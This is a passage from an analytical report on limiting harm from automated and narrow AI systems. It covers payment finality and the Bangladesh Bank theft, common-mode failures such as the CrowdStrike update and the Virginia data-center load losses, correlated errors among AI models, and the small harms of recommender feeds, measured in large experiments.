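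Payment finality loosens the coupling between banks, because one bank's failure no longer undoes payments among the others. But it also protects mistaken payments from reversal. A rule that made every error easy to reverse would let failures spread further, so a regulator can't just ask for as much reversibility as possible.

The payer can still ask for the money back or sue. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. The cause was confusing payment software, not AI, and three people had approved the transfer. Citibank noticed within a day. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and a federal judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the mistake.

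### Cards, instant payments and large-value systems

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which recovers it from the merchant. Cardholders usually have up to 120 days to complain, and the merchant can contest the claim. A successful chargeback refunds the customer but can shift the loss to the merchant without reducing it, because a merchant who has already shipped the goods may lose both the goods and the money.

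Instant payments leave almost no time for correction. Since October 2025, banks in the eurozone have had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds at any hour. TIPS, the central banks' instant payment system, executed 99.99 percent of its transfers within five seconds in 2025, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. A payer's bank can request a recall, but it usually needs the recipient's agreement, which a thief won't give. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, even if nobody recovers the money. The sending and receiving banks split the cost.

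Large-value systems carry payments between banks. The eurozone's system, T2, processed 99.7 percent of payments in under two minutes in 2025. On its busiest day, half of the payments settled within 25 seconds.

| | Time to settle | Who can reverse a mistake | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards | Usually a day or more | Cardholder's bank, under the card network's rules | Merchant may contest it or go out of business |
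| Instant payments | Seconds | Usually only the recipient | Thief moves the money on |
| Large-value systems | Seconds to minutes | Recipient, or a court | Finality, and often a foreign legal system |

The largest loss from a program that sends wrong payments can therefore differ greatly between payment systems, even if the program's error rate and payment limit are the same.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

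In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT credentials to order payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders totaled $951 million, according to a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer. The systems involved were ordinary software. The New York Fed first rejected orders that lacked the names of intermediary banks, but the hackers added the names and sent the orders again. In all, five payments went through automatically.

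| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Requested | $951 million |
| Stopped in New York | About $850 million |
| Paid out | $101 million |
| Returned from Sri Lanka | $20 million |
| Returned from the Philippines | About $15 million |
| Still missing | About $66 million |

Most of the money stayed in New York through luck. The hackers wanted much of it sent to a bank branch in Manila whose address contained the word "Jupiter", also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions. The match led the New York Fed to look more closely, but it had already made the five payments. Fortune (2016) reports that a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka came back because the hackers had misspelled the recipient's name.

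The orders were unusual enough that a simple statistical check might have caught them. Over the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent fewer than two payment orders per working day, and none were for payments to individuals. That Thursday, 35 arrived within about four hours, mostly for payments to individuals. Card companies already looked for odd patterns in real time, while the New York Fed typically reviewed payments a day later.

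The other $81 million went to four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines. What happened next shows how quickly the share of stolen money that can be recovered can fall. The details come from Bangladesh Bank's complaint, which a judge assumed to be true when deciding early motions in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2022). RCBC denies that it took part in the theft.

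- **Friday 5 February.** About $23 million left the accounts. RCBC froze them that evening, but a manager had the freeze lifted 45 minutes later.
- **Monday 8 February.** Bangladesh Bank sent messages asking RCBC to stop payment. Someone had signed RCBC out of its SWIFT server the day before, so nobody there received them.
- **Tuesday 9 February.** RCBC received the messages at 9:11 a.m. and forwarded them to the branch. Staff then moved out another $58.2 million, most of it before noon, according to the same court's 2023 ruling. The bank froze the accounts at 3:31 p.m., when they held $68,336.

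The first freeze would have saved about 72 percent of the $81 million if it had lasted, but the second saved less than 0.1 percent. Much of the money went through casinos, where players could exchange it for chips and then exchange the chips for cash.

Bangladesh Bank was slow to respond because the hackers had disabled the printer for its SWIFT messages and struck just before the weekend in Dhaka. Staff first saw the fraudulent orders on Saturday, about 36 hours after the money had left. They e-mailed, phoned and faxed the New York Fed, but all the contacts they had found worked only on weekdays.

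Efforts to recover the money through the courts have gone on for ten years. BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025) reports that a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation in September 2025. According to The New Nation, police didn't know whether RCBC had acknowledged the order. A suit against RCBC in New York was still before the court in March 2026. On 25 November 2026, police missed the deadline for their report on the theft for the hundredth time, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com.

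### The T2 outage of February 2025

On 27 February 2025, defective hardware stopped both T2 and its sister system T2S, which settles trades in shares and bonds. T2S was down from 08:07 and T2 from 10:15, according to ESMA's *On the treatment of settlement fails*. No AI was involved. The two systems handle more than €3 trillion of payments and trades a day, and for several hours banks could not use them to pay each other.

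Diagnosis took much of the time, as it did at Knight Capital. According to TechSpot, the operators first blamed a database error, and switching to the backup would have copied such an error across. They identified the faulty hardware only in the afternoon. An ECB official told Reuters that the hardware had several backups of its own, but they had not taken over (TimesLIVE, 2025).

The outage delayed wages, pensions and welfare payments, and problems lasted into Friday morning (Daily Sabah). The Swiss stock exchange caught up by extending its settlement day and opened normally on Friday (Tuoi Tre News). After similar outages in 2020, the ECB confirmed that all delayed transactions went through once the system was running again.

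T2 handles thousands of times as much money in a day as the hackers stole from Bangladesh Bank, yet its failure was far easier to undo than the theft. The payment orders still existed and the money was still in the right accounts, so the operators only had to restart the system and work through the queue. Some of the harm was permanent, since a late pension can mean a missed rent payment, but the operators didn't have to get any money back from recipients. This suggests that an automatic payment system should stop when the right action is uncertain, if it can restart within hours. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a stoppage of several weeks, because companies that can't receive money eventually fail.

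Availability statistics show little of this. T2 was available 99.8 percent of the time in 2025, above its target of 99.7 percent. It runs for about 4,100 measured hours a year, so a seven-hour outage lowers annual availability by only 0.17 percentage points.

### Cancelled trades

Stock exchanges can cancel a completed transaction without the consent of both sides, which payment systems usually can't do. Under the "clearly erroneous" rules that US exchanges adopted after 2009, a trader had 30 minutes to request a review, and the exchange could cancel trades priced far enough from a reference price. This works because the exchange has records of both sides, and because shares and money change hands only later, now usually on the next business day. The exchange can therefore cancel a trade before settlement, without reversing a final transfer.

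Exchanges limit their power to cancel mistaken trades because someone who bought a share at a mistaken price may already have sold it, and would owe a share they no longer have if the purchase were cancelled. When an error affected more than 20 stocks, exchanges generally cancelled a trade only if its price was off by at least 30 percent. Under this rule, they cancelled trades in only six of the stocks that Knight Capital's router had bought and sold by mistake.

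Cancelling erroneous trades may not undo what people did in response to the error. On 3 June 2024 a technical fault let Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, trade at $185. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled those trades. But some customers of the broker Interactive Brokers had seen the low price and placed orders to buy at any available price. When trading resumed, those orders went through at up to about $740,000 a share. The exchange let the purchases stand, and the broker lost $48 million.

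### Where AI acts in payments

Fraud screening is the oldest and probably the largest use of AI in payments. Card networks have used neural networks to score payments since the 1990s. A model estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent, and the bank then applies its rules to approve it, refuse it or ask the customer for more proof. In January 2025 SWIFT added AI that looks for unusual payments across its network, the kind of check that the New York Fed lacked in 2016.

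The right threshold for holding a payment depends on how much of the money the bank can expect to recover if the payment is fraudulent. Leaving aside recovery costs, a bank should hold a payment if the chance of fraud times the amount it would fail to recover exceeds the cost of the delay. For a £1,000 payment and a delay that costs £5, that threshold is a 5 percent chance of fraud if the bank expects to recover 90 percent of the money, but about 0.6 percent if it expects to recover only 20 percent. A bank that moved a well-tested screening model from cards to instant payments, which are harder to reverse, without changing the threshold would let through far too much fraud.

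AI may also help banks decide when to release their own payments. Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai tested this in a 2025 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They gave a general-purpose ChatGPT model simulated problems in which a bank had limited cash and several payments due. Without special training, the model kept sensible reserves and put urgent payments first. The experiment used short scenarios and moved no real money, so it provides little evidence about rare errors.

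Agents that pay on a customer's behalf are newer. Visa and Mastercard both announced programs for them in April 2025, and that September OpenAI began letting some US users buy goods inside ChatGPT. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, customers sign a digital "mandate" that can limit what an agent buys and how much it spends. Most of these agents run on general-purpose models, so they aren't narrow AI in Aguirre's sense, but a program that only reorders printer ink could make the same mistakes.

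The cost of an agent's mistake depends on how the agent pays. A cardholder can dispute a charge, although the bank might decide that authorizing the agent also authorized the purchase. Other agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar. Blockchain transfers normally have no chargeback, so the customer depends on the seller volunteering a refund or the token's issuer freezing the funds.

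Central banks and regulators have so far worried more about shared dependence than about reversibility. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined how financial firms rely on a few critical AI suppliers (FSB, 2025). According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board also found that authorities were at an "early stage" of monitoring AI and found it especially hard to track dependence on suppliers, correlated markets, cyber risk and weak oversight of models. A month later, Oezcan (2025), of the board's secretariat, described AI adoption in finance as "not yet transformational" and noted that existing rules already address many of the weaknesses. Adoption has probably grown since. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms reported that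 only 2 percent of their AI uses made decisions fully autonomously.

### Delays, limits and escrow

Designers can make payments reversible before settlement, when cancelling one doesn't disturb other banks' payments. The simplest way is to hold each payment before settling it. If half of the remaining errors come to light every six hours, a 24-hour hold catches about 94 percent of them. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours.

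A hold helps only if someone uses the time to check the payment. A one-business-day hold on the Bangladesh Bank orders would have run out on Friday, before anyone in Dhaka had seen them. But the New York Fed sent questions that day about the four payments to the Philippines. If it had held the payments until it got an answer, all $81 million would have stayed in New York.

Delays also hold up honest payments. After the theft, Bangladesh Bank had the New York Fed confirm each order by phone with one of a few officials whose voices it had on record. Within months, the New York Fed wanted to drop this check because it slowed genuine transfers, two sources told Reuters (Fortune, August 2016). Checking only unusual orders would cause less delay, but the screening would have to recognize them.

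Limits reduce L instead of raising r. If a program can send at most £10,000 an hour and its owner checks it every eight hours, it can lose no more than £80,000 between checks. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, the limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. In 2021, Brazil's central bank capped night-time transfers between individuals at 1,000 reais (then under $200) by default, after criminals kidnapped people and forced them to send money through Pix, the country's instant payment system.

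In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive or a deadline passes. This would suit many purchases by AI agents, since the customer could inspect the order before the seller got paid. It works less well for services that the customer can't return. The third party also needs a fair way to settle disputes, and it has to be trustworthy because it controls the money.

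## One narrow system deployed everywhere and failing at once

Spending limits and delays cap what one payment program can lose, but a bank may run the same program for thousands of customers. Likewise, a utility might install the same voltage controller at 1,000 substations, where each controller could damage at most one transformer. If one flaw can set off all the controllers at once, the utility could have up to 1,000 damaged transformers. Engineers call the simultaneous failure of many units from one shared cause, such as identical software, a common-mode failure.

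### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each controller has a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a day, whether the controllers fail independently or all together. The chance of a very bad day is completely different:

| | Independent controllers | Identical controllers that always fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
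| Chance of a day without failures | 36.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Chance of 10 or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The identical controllers are more dangerous but will probably have the better record at first, as with the two trading bots that had the same expected loss. The identical set has a 69 percent chance of getting through a year without a failure, while at least one of the independent controllers will fail on most days.

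The average also doesn't show that damage can grow faster than the number of failures. If one controller fails, its neighbors may be able to hold the voltage, and a repair crew can go to the substation. If all the controllers fail at once, none are left to hold the voltage, and there are far too few crews to repair them.

Most real units fall between the two columns. Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to describe this in the 1970s, the beta-factor model. For two units that each fail with probability p, β is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause that disables the other unit too. Then:

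P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the probability of losing both units is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. If the units failed independently, it would be 1 in a million. Losing both is therefore about 50 times as likely when one failure in twenty has a shared cause.

A third unit barely helps, because in the simplest version of the model the shared cause disables it as well. This is a reason not to rely on backups, separate from Perrow's worry that they make a system more complex. For two copies of the same software that receive the same input, β is close to 1, so the second copy protects against a broken computer but hardly at all against a bug.

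### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company whose Falcon program watches business computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a routine Falcon update for Windows computers, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was under 1 percent of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare around the world, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

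Falcon includes AI models, but the faulty part was a set of ordinary matching rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the rules crashed the machines:

1. In February 2024 a new version of Falcon introduced a template for rules with 21 fields. The code that filled in the fields supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests and the first few updates had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value.
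3. The July update asked for a specific value in that field. A checking program approved it, because that program also assumed there were 21 values.
4. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not help the machines that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so those machines usually crashed again before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a separate key to unlock an encrypted disk. If that took 15 minutes per computer, 8.5 million computers would need about 2.1 million hours of work, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines online was about 99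 percent of its usual level.

A crash that takes 15 minutes to fix is easy to reverse on one computer. When millions of computers crashed at once, repairs took days because the speed of recovery depended on how many technicians were available. An estimate of reversibility therefore has to include how many units might need repair at the same time.

### Data centers that leave the grid together

Units can also fail together because their owners chose similar settings, even if the equipment differs. The data centers clustered in Northern Virginia use batteries and backup generators to protect their computers from grid disturbances. Conventional automation, not AI, controls the switch between grid and backup power.

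On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line. Relays disconnected the line within milliseconds, then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared, which is normal practice. Each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage, making six in 82 seconds. Many data centers count such dips, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. After three dips in a minute, they typically switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid at that moment. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centers.

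A sudden loss of demand upsets the grid's balance just as a loss of generation does. Frequency and voltage rose in 2024, but not to dangerous levels.

A larger event occurred on 22 July 2026, after a conductor pulled loose on another line in the area. Data centers using almost 3,000 MW switched to backup power within half a minute. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, this raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW of load disconnected in response about a minute later. High voltage had set off a similar feedback loop in Spain. PJM puts the Virginia total at about 3,800 MW, its largest such loss, while *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives roughly 3,000 MW.

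This time, operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centers reconnected within half an hour (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Switching to backup costs a single data center little and protects expensive equipment, so an inspector who examined each site separately might well have approved all of them.

NERC had warned of the problem eleven weeks earlier. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, the most serious of the three levels described in Lauby (2026), *NERC Large Load Actions*. The alert lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including collecting data centers' protection settings and working with the centers so that they do not disconnect during ordinary faults. Load could fall within seconds, leaving "little or no room for real-time responses", as PJM (2026) told its members. But companies only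 had to report on their progress, and NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) states that they would face no penalty for failing to take the actions.

In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of 2026, and NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first set will not specify how large a disturbance a data center must ride through without disconnecting. That requirement will probably follow in 2027, three years after the first incident.

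### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer.

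An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this kind of supervision can break down. Suppose ten remote workers supervise 500 cars and take 30 seconds to answer each request, so together they can handle 1,200 requests an hour. If each car asks once an hour, they receive 500 requests, well below their limit. Then suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every six minutes of driving. The workers can still release only 1,200 cars an hour, and each drives for a tenth of an hour before it stops again, so on average only 120 cars are moving and the other 380 are stopped in the street.

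It is sensible for one confused driverless car to stop and ask for help, but when hundreds do it at once, they can block an ambulance or a fire engine. The cars share a city, a rule for when to ask and a limited number of people to answer, so this can happen even without a shared bug. A safety case that counts on human help should state how many units can get it at the same time. The same applies to a control room that supervises 1,000 voltage controllers and expects to take over one or two.

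### Programs written by separate teams

If identical systems fail together, an obvious remedy is to use different ones. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. If three programs fail independently, each with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability about 3p². At p = 0.001, that is about 3 in a million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a single program.

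*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities, working without contact with each other, wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of one million. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as independence would predict. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult and made similar mistakes there.

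The result upset supporters of the method, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing the experiment. The experiment showed that nobody can work out the reliability of the combination by multiplying the individual failure rates, but it didn't show that voting is useless.

Testing the combination directly doesn't solve this problem for the most dangerous systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates such systems need. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, a single machine would run for more than 100,000 years on average before failing once.

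*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected. Most of the shared mistakes came from one geometry problem. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

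Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But the average for single programs includes one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average is about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting is much less effective against errors that many programs share.

### Correlated errors across AI models

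Research on language models suggests the same conclusion and shows how much protection a buyer gets from choosing a different supplier. These models are general-purpose, so the results apply to narrow AI only by analogy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one test with three wrong options per question, two models that each picked a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed much more often, especially if they shared a developer or architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so as models improve, they may share more of the mistakes they still make.

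An extreme example is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 benchmark in which models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting remains in practice. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, that 44 percent dropped to 24.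 Changing the prompt or the programming language made little difference. Several of the models were small or old, so newer ones might do better or worse.

They also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This matters for containment because the worst case usually involves unusual conditions. Two voltage controllers from different suppliers might respond differently on ordinary days but make the same mistake in a voltage surge that neither was trained on.

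Different suppliers often train on the same public data, and Ghanem cites this as a reason not to treat a second vendor's model as an independent check. A different kind of check, such as a formal proof or a fixed rule, is more likely to catch what a learned model misses, at least for the faults it covers. A simple voltage limit in hardware may therefore add more protection than a second neural network.

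Diversity also helps without voting. Falcon's Linux and macOS versions did not use the faulty file, so Linux and Mac computers kept running, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms. Suppose the utility uses one design for 500 of its voltage controllers and another for the rest, with p = 0.001 and β = 0.05 as before. The chance of losing all 1,000 on a given day falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. The chance of losing at least half of them nearly doubles, to about 2 in 1,000, because either design could fail. Using two designs is therefore safer if the grid can survive the loss of 500 controllers but not 1,000, and riskier if it cannot survive the loss of 500.

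### Algorithmic monoculture

Companies may not choose enough variety in the algorithms they use by themselves. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when several employers adopt the same algorithm, they can all end up with worse hires, even if the algorithm doesn't malfunction and is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

A small example shows how. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to them. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. A recruiter usually ranks the candidates correctly, but 20 percent of the time swaps the best and the worst. The algorithm makes this mistake only 12 percent of the time. If both firms use it, they get the same list. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

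| | Other firm uses its own recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **This firm uses its own recruiter** | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 6.01 | 5.40 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they get 5.40 each, less than the 5.48 they got when both used fallible recruiters. If the first firm wrongly hires the worst candidate, a second firm with its own recruiter will usually notice that the best one is still available, while a second firm using the same list repeats the mistake and takes the middle candidate.

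The result shows that a regulator can't infer from a system's popularity, or from its accuracy in each firm's own tests, that everyone is better off when they all use it. It doesn't prove that monoculture is harmful in general, because the loss here is small and would disappear with a more accurate algorithm. If the algorithm never made this mistake, both firms would get 6.00.

### Staged rollout and what it misses

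In a staged rollout, a developer sends an update to a small group of machines first, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike skipped this step and sent the faulty file to all its customers' online Windows machines. If it had started with one machine in a thousand, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since added staged deployment for these updates and lets customers choose when to receive them.

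This works very well for faults that appear quickly and on every machine, but it is less reliable for rare ones. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, there is a 43 percent chance that none of the first 8,500 machines will show it. Missing such a fault may not matter much, since it would later affect only about 850 of the 8.5 million machines.

Faults that appear only after a shared trigger are much worse, because they can affect no machines during the rollout and all of them afterwards. The mismatch between 20 and 21 fields had been on customers' computers since February, and several updates had worked despite it. A slow rollout of the February version would probably not have revealed it, because no rule yet used the last field. The data centers in Virginia could run for years with the same settings until a nearby line failed. Even a long trial with a few driverless taxis would not have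 revealed a shortage of remote workers.

Developers can look for some of these triggers, for example by simulating a citywide power cut for the whole fleet. They can also keep part of a fleet on the previous version, so that some units will still work if a new fault gets through every stage. But the old version may also have faults, and delaying an update is risky when it fixes a flaw that attackers already use. With four stages a day apart, the last machines stay exposed for three days, the kind of delay CrowdStrike designed its rapid updates to avoid.

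## Small harms summed over millions of people by recommender systems

A staged rollout can also miss a fault that never sets off an alarm. Suppose the utility's 1,000 voltage controllers all run 1 percent higher than necessary. Every reading stays within legal limits and no transformer burns out. But many appliances draw more power at a higher voltage, so customers might use 0.5 to 1 percent more electricity. Hardly anyone would notice this on a bill, but across a million households that each pay £1,000 a year, it would cost £5 million to £10 million a year.

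Diffuse harm is tiny for each person but large in total. A pricing algorithm could cause it by overcharging each customer a few pennies. The largest and most disputed examples are recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products each person sees.

Perrow's theory explains how several failures combine into an accident, so it is little help with recommender systems, which can do harm while every part works as its designers intended. Someone reads a recommended post and feels slightly worse, and at no point should an operator have stepped in. The largest loss from any single choice is close to zero, so estimating the consequence ceiling one event at a time would give a feed about the same ceiling as a Go program.

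### How a feed ranker works

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which means the chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching. Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. It worked roughly like this:

1. **Candidates.** The program gathered about 1,500 recent posts, around half of them from accounts the user followed.
2. **Predictions.** A neural network estimated the chance that the user would respond to each post in each of ten ways, such as liking it, replying or lingering on it for two minutes.
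3. **Score.** The program multiplied each chance by a fixed weight and added up the results.
4. **Selection.** The highest-scoring posts went to the top, after some filtering to keep one author from filling the screen.
5. **Feedback.** The user's responses became training data for the next predictions, and authors could see which of their posts did well.

In April 2023 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, and a 1 percent chance each of reposting it and replying. For an insulting post about a politician, the chances are 4 percent for a like, 2 percent for a repost and 4 percent for a reply. Leaving out the other seven responses, the scores are:

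- Photo: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.195
- Insult: 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.58

The insult scores three times as high, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. X has since changed its system, but recommender systems still usually predict users' responses and rank by them.

### When engagement displaces what people value

Platforms rank by engagement because they can measure it billions of times a day, whereas they would have to ask people what they value. Engagement is only a proxy for that value. A furious reply, for example, counts as much as a delighted one, so a ranker that optimizes hard enough for engagement may produce more of it while giving people less of what they value.

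*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happened on Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers collected the top ten tweets the ranker chose for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order.

The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much individual ratings typically differ from the average. The ranker's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the user's political opponents (0.24 SD) than tweets in the chronological feed. Users said they wanted to see the ranker's tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site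 longer.

The proxy therefore seems to have failed for political posts but worked fairly well for the rest. The audit covered only one moment and may have missed part of the effect. If authors learn that anger gets attention and write angrier posts, those posts appear in the chronological feed too. On the other hand, a bad feeling right after reading a tweet may not last.

A better proxy is hard to find. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common.

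Platforms can improve a ranking if they measure the harm. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* reports that Facebook gave comments and shares less weight after internal studies found that removing some engagement incentives reduced bullying reports and views of misinformation.

### The arithmetic of small effects

An experiment compares a group whose feed has changed with a group whose feed has not. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people they need in each group is:

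n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Effect | People needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 |

Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people, but the smaller effect may still matter. Suppose a feed with 1 billion users raises everyone's score on a depression scale by 0.01 SD, and doctors consider a score serious if it is at least 2 SD above the original average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the number of people above that line rises by roughly 545,000, from about 22.8 million to 23.3 million. A trial with a few thousand people would almost certainly report no significant effect.

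Multiplying by the number of users can also make a small measurement error look like a large harm. If unhappy people are slightly more likely to drop out of one group than the other, a survey can show a difference of 0.01 SD even when the feed has no effect. Benefits also add up across users, and a billion people use these products at least partly because they enjoy them. The number of users is a reason to measure carefully, but it isn't evidence that the average effect is harmful.

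### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments took place around the US presidential election of 2020, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. They mainly looked for changes in political attitudes, including affective polarization, which is hostility toward people in the opposing party. Four of the experiments changed what people saw:

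- **Chronological feed.** Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, showed people the newest posts first for three months. The journalist Mathew Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarization did not change significantly.
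- **No reshares.** About 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). They saw far less political news, again with no change in polarization.
- **Fewer like-minded sources.** Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically similar sources from 54 to 36 percent of what people saw. The experiment covered 23,377 users over three months and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.
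- **No access.** In the fourth experiment, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users took part, and researchers randomly chose some of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. The effects on polarization were close to zero.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed on Facebook also cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Meta could not block publication, but it helped choose the studies' research questions. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought this limited the researchers' independence but still called the studies rigorous.

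These experiments could also detect small effects. By the formula above, an experiment with 23,377 people in two equal groups could detect an effect of about 0.037 SD. For affective polarization, Nyhan and colleagues report a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD, presumably because they surveyed the same people beforehand and could adjust for their earlier views. The lack of a visible effect is therefore good evidence that making these changes for one person over three months did very little to that person's attitudes.

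### Experiments without the platforms' help

Later researchers found ways to change people's feeds without a platform's permission. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered posts on X as people opened the site. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week in the summer of 2024, some of the 1,256 participants saw far fewer of these posts and others saw more.

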